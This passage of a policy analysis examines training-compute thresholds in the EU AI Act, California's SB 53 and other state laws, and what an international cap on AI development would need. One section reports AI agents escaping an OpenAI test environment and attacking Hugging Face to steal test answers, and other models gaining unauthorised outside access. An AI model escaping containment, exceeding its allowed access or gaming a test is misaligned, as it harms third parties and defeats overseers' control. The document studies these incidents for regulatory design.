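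The Commission sensibly exempts research from the count, because an experiment that teaches engineers to train more efficiently doesn't belong to any one model. But such an experiment may do more for the next generation of models than a large training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the total compute that a company spends on improving AI. They accept that the boundaries will be fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

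### When another company changes the model

Many companies start with an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further. The European Commission considers such a company responsible for the resulting model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The threshold is a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would let people who modify small models use more data before they became responsible.

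Suppose a retailer downloads a model with a trillion weights that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The retailer fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of customer service records. By the 6ND formula, this takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original. Europe's threshold for becoming the provider is a third of the original, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the retailer is far below it. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

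If the retailer can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For an original in the systemic-risk tier, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the retailer is still under the limit. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. This penalizes the modifier for the developer's secrecy. Someone modifying a model of almost 10^25 FLOP could use about 3.3 × 10^24 if the developer had published the figure, but only a hundredth of that if it had not.

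In California, the retailer's position is as unclear as Airbnb's with Qwen. Curl thinks the statute seems to count the base model's compute, which would put the retailer's version above 10^26. But the California Department of Technology's page also defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the frontier model definition requires. The retailer has used about a thousandth of that, so on this reading it owns a frontier model without being a frontier developer. A court could plausibly rule either way, and the ruling would matter to a retailer with $500 million in revenue.

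The European rule also has a gap. If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the systemic-risk line of 10^25, and another company adds 2.4 × 10^24, or 30 percent, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. But the first company stayed under 10^25 and the second added less than a third, so neither clearly has to notify anyone. The Commission treats the one-third rule as indicative and looks at cases individually, which may be enough for Europe. An international cap would have to count a model's total training compute across every owner. Otherwise, several companies could take turns training the same model until it passed the cap.

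The Commission set its lowest line, 10^23 FLOP, more carefully than the other two. It started from the preamble's statement that models with a billion parameters and plenty of data should count as general-purpose, then estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. After consultation, it raised its proposed figure because the smallest examples were research models that it thought were unrepresentative. The line also has exceptions. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be general-purpose.

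### Anthropic's disclosure and the quarrel over 10^25

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had been overestimating the compute used to train the company's Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and said the threshold had already left an incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging Face outside the rules.

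This seriously undermines the American threshold. California's legislators meant 10^26 to mark the frontier, but one of the frontier companies had trained mostly below it that year.

McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and didn't name the ones above the threshold. According to backslashN, a follow-up clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other work after the main run. Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, to exceed 10^26. It is unclear from the reported remarks whether Anthropic counts discarded synthetic data or the training of a larger teacher model, and by the arithmetic above those choices can move a model across a threshold. The remarks cover only released models. They also don't cover how much compute other developers use, since Anthropic has no access to its rivals'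 data.

Anthropic supported California's bill with 10^26 as a starting point, but IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and so has more models between the two thresholds.

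The most prominent critic is David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser. In October he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and said that a bill Anthropic had drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a fuller version of his argument from 30 November. He said that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that the rule would protect incumbents because smaller companies would bear compliance costs that rich laboratories can absorb.

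The factor of a hundred has proved too high. Four days later, McCandlish revealed that some frontier models had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, putting them less than ten times above the proposed threshold. Even Grok 4, which had the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, is only 50 times above it.

Sacks has a stronger case that the threshold will come to cover startups. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 cost around $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and GovAI forecasts that 100 to 300 models will exceed the threshold by 2028. A revenue test like California's would address most of this concern, since a startup could train above 10^25 and still avoid the heavier duties until it had grown. Anthropic's recommendation, as reported, is about large developers anyway.

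A treaty can't use that answer, because a small company's model is as dangerous as the same model from a large one. A cap has to bind both, and a cap at 10^25 would bar the startup from a whole class of products. Sacks's complaint about costs is fairly weak against a reporting law but much stronger against a ban. A drafter who chose 10^25 would need a reason to think that models just above it are dangerous. Neither side of the American argument has tried to give one, because neither was proposing a ban at that level.

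### How better training methods erode a fixed line

If developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given ability, an ability that takes C₀ today will take C₀ / g^t after t years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) brings together three estimates, in which the required compute halves every 8, 6 and 7.5 months, so g is between about 3 and 4. If g is 3, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. At that rate, after a little over two years, a developer who obeys a cap of 10^25 can build what a cap of 10^26 would have allowed at the start.

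Other estimates of g differ wildly.

| Yearly gain (g) | Where the estimate comes from | Time until a 10^26 ability needs only 10^25 | Compute it needs after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Near the three estimates above | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
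| 10 | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16 | Low end from MIRI | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | High end from MIRI | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes from a 2024 study. The higher figures are less reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year. It had so little data that it calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fitted a line to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. Its estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, which most older estimates leave out, and measures how fast others catch up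 with an existing ability.

A cap has to account for catching up, so MIRI is asking the right question even if 60 turns out to be too high. But all these rates come from years when developers were free to build ever larger models, and a treaty would end that freedom. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many gains appear only at large scale. An earlier estimate had efficiency rising 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year, but the paper estimates that for a very small run of 10^16 FLOP the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. If so, a cap that limited the size of training runs would also somewhat slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. McCandlish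 expects AI systems to speed up that progress as they take over more of the research into algorithms.

A fixed domestic compute threshold can become both too low and too high. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so more and more models exceed a fixed threshold, while better methods let dangerous models stay below it. The Reason Foundation predicted this for California, where a fixed threshold would miss efficient new models and still cover inefficient old ones, though it assumed that efficiency doubles only every 16 months. In 2025 Epoch AI suggested that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with hundreds of models. Anthropic now wants the threshold lowered tenfold, and an international cap would also have to be lowered over time.

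Defining the threshold by something other than compute could avoid constant revision. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on a model's loss in predicting text, along with other measurements. A better algorithm reaches a given loss with less compute, so a limit on loss would automatically lower the amount of compute allowed. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore stop at the permitted loss and keep adding capabilities through reinforcement learning.

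If the cap stays in FLOP and has to fall, it becomes harder to police. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that rate, does about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 such chips, a run of 10^25 needs 2,900, and a run of 10^24 needs 290. That range runs from a very large data centre down to a corner of an ordinary one. backslashN drew this lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. Plan A, one proposal for an international agreement, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if the necessary cluster keeps shrinking. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the truly dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that a model like Claude Fable 5.0, which may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP when Anthropic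 built it, would still take about 10^26 with the methods of late 2026.

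## The EU presumption: notification, rebuttal and designation

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the systemic-risk tier, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that tier. Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out both procedures, and a cap based on compute would need something similar to deal with harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it.

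### Which models belong in the tier

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also enters the tier if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute serves only as evidence of high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its *provider* shows otherwise. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

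In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as the technology advances, and says the term does not refer to a fixed level. A model as good as today's leaders might not qualify if it were released in 2032, because other models would be far more capable by then. A cap on a fixed degree of danger therefore could not use this definition.

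### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model.

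The notification is short and needs no evidence about safety. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider arrived at it. According to the preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, early notice is especially important for models that anyone will be able to download, because the rules are harder to apply after release.

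If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so delaying notification gives the provider no legal advantage.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

A provider can include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and must do more than raise some doubt, because the Commission will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

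A provider's most direct argument is that its model is weaker than its compute suggests. The Commission accepts test results as evidence, including forecasts based on the performance of smaller versions of the model. It strongly advises providers to add other information relevant to the model's ability, such as the number of parameters, the training methods, how the data was selected, and the tools the model is expected to use. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have an easier case than one at 5 × 10^25. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP weakens the inference that a model near the threshold is less capable, because a fairly modest training run can evidently produce a leading model.

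A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines don't specify what would make this argument succeed, but they don't allow a provider to rely on its safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. The European Commission reasons in its published FAQ that a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risk, but at an acceptable level.

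This rule makes the EU rebuttal very different from certification. Developers who succeed in a rebuttal will usually do so by showing that their model is weak, while a treaty's certifier would have to decide whether a strong model is safe, with safeguards as a large part of the evidence. An honest developer of the world's best model could hardly win an EU rebuttal, however careful it had been. A treaty could copy parts of the EU procedure but would need a different test from the EU's.

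Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision to respond to and gives it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision. If it rejects the arguments, the duties of the systemic-risk tier apply from the moment the model met the condition, and filing a rebuttal does not suspend them. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information was seriously wrong, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

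### One provider's calendar

Suppose a Belgian company called Babelwerk wants to build a model that works well in all 24 official EU languages. It plans to train 140 billion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The extra languages account for much of the compute, and Babelwerk expects the model to be well behind the leading models at coding and science. Training will run at a steady pace for 100 days.

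| Date in 2027 | Event | Babelwerk's position |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March | The board approves the training run | It now knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Monday 8 March | The two-week period begins | It should notify without delay |
| Monday 22 March | Last day to notify | It files, with arguments and forecast test results |
| 1 April | Training starts | No systemic-risk duties under the presumption yet |
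| 17 June | Training passes 10^25 FLOP | The duties begin, although the rebuttal is pending |
| 10 July | Training ends | It sends the Commission actual test results |
| 1 September | The Commission accepts the rebuttal | The duties end |

The period begins on a Monday because the Commission's 2026 procedural rules start such periods on the working day after the event. Babelwerk files on 22 March, before its model exists. It can train a few small models, measure how their scores improve with compute, and extrapolate to the full run. The European Commission confirms in the same answers that it may consider better evidence that arrives later, so the July test results can still help.

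Babelwerk has to carry out all the duties of the systemic-risk tier for 11 weeks, from 17 June to 1 September, for a model that the Commission ends up excusing. If the Commission had accepted the rebuttal before 17 June, the duties would never have begun. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and Babelwerk can't make it decide sooner.

Now suppose that in November Babelwerk uses reinforcement learning to make the model excellent at programming. The Commission treats everything that the same provider develops from one main training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. Babelwerk doesn't start a new procedure, but it must tell the Commission that the facts have changed, and it could return to the tier.

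Under a cap, Babelwerk could not start training on 1 April without prior approval, so a certifier that failed to decide would in effect refuse it. A treaty would therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens if it is missed. If approval were automatic, an overworked certifier could let dangerous models through. Automatic refusal would give a certifier that dislikes the applicant, or the applicant's government, a reason to do nothing. A fairer rule might keep the ban in place but automatically send the case to another body.

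Europe's willingness to consider forecasts would be useful in a treaty that bans development. States could permit training based on forecasts and withdraw permission if the actual results were much better than expected. But Hooker found that researchers have a poor record of forecasting particular abilities, which are what a certifier would most want to know about. Compulsory tests during training, as well as at the end, would make such permission safer.

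### Designation below the line

The Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of weights;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
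- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its test results, including its autonomy, its adaptability and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses in the EU;
- its number of registered users.

No item on the list is decisive. According to the preamble, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission should make an overall assessment. The list mixes signs of ability with signs of popularity, so the Commission could designate a middling model with millions of users or a small model with unusual ability. For agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), though, the Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive in practice.

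After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission designates a model on 1 October 2027, the provider can first ask for a reassessment around 1 April 2028. If the Commission confirms the designation after a review on 1 June, the provider has to wait until about 1 December to ask again.

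Babelwerk would not have this right to request reassessment if it lost its rebuttal, because the six-month procedure in Article 52 covers models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII, and rejecting a rebuttal is a different kind of decision. The Commission has said that its decisions on rebuttals may set conditions for a later reassessment, so Babelwerk's options would depend on the terms of its decision.

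The EU uses designation to cover distilled models and others that get more ability from less compute. A treaty would need something similar, or developers could lawfully build dangerous models below the cap. But designation under the AI Act adds duties to a model that stays on sale, whereas under a cap it would ban a model that had been lawful, possibly after people had downloaded the weights. Treaty inspectors would have to look for such models during training, when the evidence is weakest and the criteria about users would not help.

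Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. For a treaty, a public list of certified models would matter more, because customers, data centres and other governments could use it to recognise unlawful models.

### The powers behind the procedure

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce its risks. It can also restrict a model in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Such an order normally follows a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

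The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. If Babelwerk's turnover is €40 million, the maximum fine is more than a third of its turnover. For a developer with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. That should be enough to make a large company answer the Commission's letters, but it is far below the $20 billion penalty that the earlier example of a cap needed to deter hiding.

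The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026. The Commission can demand whatever access suits the evaluation, including all the access the provider's own employees have, and more. This can include the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. A developer that can't see the tests will find it harder to train a model to pass them, which should make this rule attractive to treaty drafters.

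The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing. Evaluators who have worked inside AI companies may have the most relevant experience, but their contracts may also raise the most doubts about their independence. In late November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals on how such "embedded" evaluators should work, what they may publish and how to keep them independent, with a workshop planned for January.

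Interim measures are the nearest thing in the Regulation to a cap. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent measures against a provider, including one that keeps a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must find *prima facie* (on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the Act. A cap, by contrast, would forbid a model because of its level, even if the provider had obeyed every other rule.

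A company facing a fine has more detailed protection. Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole unredacted file except the Commission's internal papers, but they can't share its contents with the company. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in its investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten.

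Those safeguards apply to fines. The 21-day period and the detailed rules on the file do not cover decisions about whether a model belongs in the tier.

| Commission decision | What it rests on | Provider's chance to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a rebuttal | The provider has not shown that its model is an exception | A draft decision and access to the file, under the guidelines; no minimum period |
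| Designating a model under Annex XIII | The Commission finds equivalent capabilities or impact | No special hearing in Article 52; reassessment after six months |
| Interim measures | Urgency, risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | No minimum period in the Regulation |
| Fine | The Commission finds a breach | At least 21 days, with detailed rules on access to the file |

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies a general right to a hearing, so they have some protection despite the gaps in the table. But the guidelines that provide for the draft decision are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

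This arrangement is reasonable in Europe, where a fine takes money from a company and classification mostly creates more work for it. Under a cap, classification would have more serious consequences than a fine, so the fixed time to reply and the access to evidence should apply to it. Access would be harder to arrange because the file might contain intelligence about a rival state's data centres, but the Regulation's use of named outside lawyers and experts is a starting point.

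### The record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The Office must therefore have some idea of which providers are in the tier, presumably from their notifications.

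Press reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the outlet the August requests went to leading developers but did not name them. In September Cornelißen wrote that most requests had gone to companies without informal contact with the Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. A month later Euronews reported that both had, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office was apparently dissatisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered, so their requests may belong to a later round.

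The October requests concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Internal use can count as being on the market if, for example, a service to customers depends on it, but a model still in testing may not qualify. A treaty that bans development can't have this exception, because it would exempt the activity the treaty bans.

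Staffing is another weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit. It already handles notifications, incident reports and the information requests. A certifier with the power to hold up every frontier model in the world would probably need many more staff.

None of this activity has involved a known dispute over classification. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the scientific panel, the complaint tools and the new duties, but mentions no rebuttal, designation or published list of models. The Commission's separate explanation of its new powers and its November call for evaluators don't mention any either. The Commission may have handled a rebuttal privately, because Article 52 requires it to publish the list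 but not its decisions on rebuttals. Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, and the same deadline can apply to a new release based on one of those older training runs.

A treaty drafter can still learn from the text. It shows that a legislature was willing to put the burden of proof on developers and to keep their duties in force while they contest the presumption. It also has gaps, such as the missing deadline, that a drafter can fix without waiting for a case. But nobody knows how long the Commission takes to decide, how strong the evidence must be to count as "manifestly" sufficient, or whether the Court would uphold a rejection. There is also no evidence on how often the Commission would wrongly excuse a dangerous model, which is what the drafter would most like to know.

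A lack of rebuttals in Europe would also be a poor guide to how many developers would attempt them under a treaty. A successful rebuttal spares a provider some testing and paperwork, but the provider has to give the Commission detailed technical information and argue that its model is not among the best. It would rather not put that in writing while telling investors the opposite. Under a cap, a developer above the threshold would need a successful rebuttal to build and sell its model at all, so nearly every such developer would apply, with its best lawyers and most favourable tests, and many would have a government's support.

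## US state laws: what a threshold triggers and what it missed

California's frontier law, SB 53, covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the model turns out to be weak, so the developer has no presumption to rebut. It doesn't have to notify anyone that it has crossed the threshold, but it must start publishing the disclosures the law requires.

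### The two steps in SB 53

The light duties took effect in January 2026. Besides publishing a web page for each released model, the developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids the developer from misleading anyone about catastrophic risks or punishing safety staff who report them to the authorities.

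Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It publishes risk summaries with each release and also sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

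The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a startup earned $200 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026, and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in early 2026. It would have only the lighter duties until the end of 2026 and the heavier ones from January 2027, though the model hadn't changed. SB 53's fines also apply only to large frontier developers, so the startup could ignore its duties in 2026 without risking a fine under SB 53, although the Attorney General might still sue it under general business law.

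The California Legislature excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. That exclusion is natural in a state law, but a treaty could not copy it because doing so would exempt the developers that other countries worry about most.

### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three state laws. The laws differ mainly in their other provisions.

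| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Scope | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risks | Much the same | Much the same |
| Filing needed before developing or operating a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
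| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for failing to file | Filing penalty after a hearing; the Attorney General can sue |

The audit is the most important difference for a treaty drafter because it is the only item in the table that requires someone other than the developer to examine the developer's work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what the companies say about them. So far, California's law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but nobody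 has to check whether a developer has followed its framework.

### What legislators took out

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to conduct safety testing, undergo a yearly outside audit and be able to shut a model down promptly. One version, according to the California State Assembly, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, set the compute threshold. Both chambers passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

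Legislators then also narrowed SB 53. Earlier versions would have required audits from 2030 and let the Attorney General make rules, but the California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed both provisions before the final version. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. When the law was about a month old, Wiener predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

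### The break-in at Hugging Face

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. City & State PA (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" unreleased model. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

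The agents running on these models escaped anyway. About 1,200 of them found a message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, Mission Local reports. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

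Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days later and announced it on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement.

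### Why SB 53 did not apply

OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His statement is close to an official ruling because his office receives the reports. But "threshold" could refer to the models' compute or to the seriousness of the event. Some commentators have suggested that the law did not cover the incident because OpenAI was still testing the models. The statute's text helps show which explanation is right.

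**The definition of an incident** is the most likely reason. The statute has four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm; such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Known harm was far smaller |
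| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Whether the episode counts as deception is debatable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because it was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. But exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously deception, and the state would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the Office of Emergency Services considered this category, it evidently interpreted it narrowly.

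The compute threshold might also have excluded the attack, since developers only have to report incidents that involve frontier models. If OpenAI had trained both models with less than 10^26 operations, it would have had no duty to report. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold in December, but had no access to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI has published a framework under SB 53, so it apparently accepts that it is a large frontier developer, but that doesn't establish how much compute it used to train these two models.

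SB 53 may not cover a model that escapes partway through training. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26. If a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 and the model escapes at 8 × 10^25, the company is already a frontier developer, but the model may not yet be a frontier model. The escape might therefore not be reportable, even if it killed someone. A treaty should define a covered model by the planned run as well as the compute used so far.

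**The models' unreleased status** is the least supported explanation. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, and the state's incident form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The state's law is clearer on this than the EU's AI Act, which excludes some models before they reach the market. OpenAI had also put out a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so that model wasn't entirely unreleased. Release does matter for the web page and the risk summaries, which a developer must publish only when it deploys a model.

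So the law would probably not have covered the attack even if both models had been far above 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would not have fixed this. Three of the four categories require actual harm, but a model that breaks out without hurting anyone usually gives regulators their best chance to learn before a worse escape happens. Under a treaty, an escape like this should at least lead the certifier to reconsider the model's certificate.

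The public would not have learned much from a report anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting by January 2027. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also criticises the state laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

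Wiener has said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The bill's audits and safety testing might have exposed a weak test environment. Its shutdown requirement would have helped less, because OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

### OpenAI's request and the state's lawsuit

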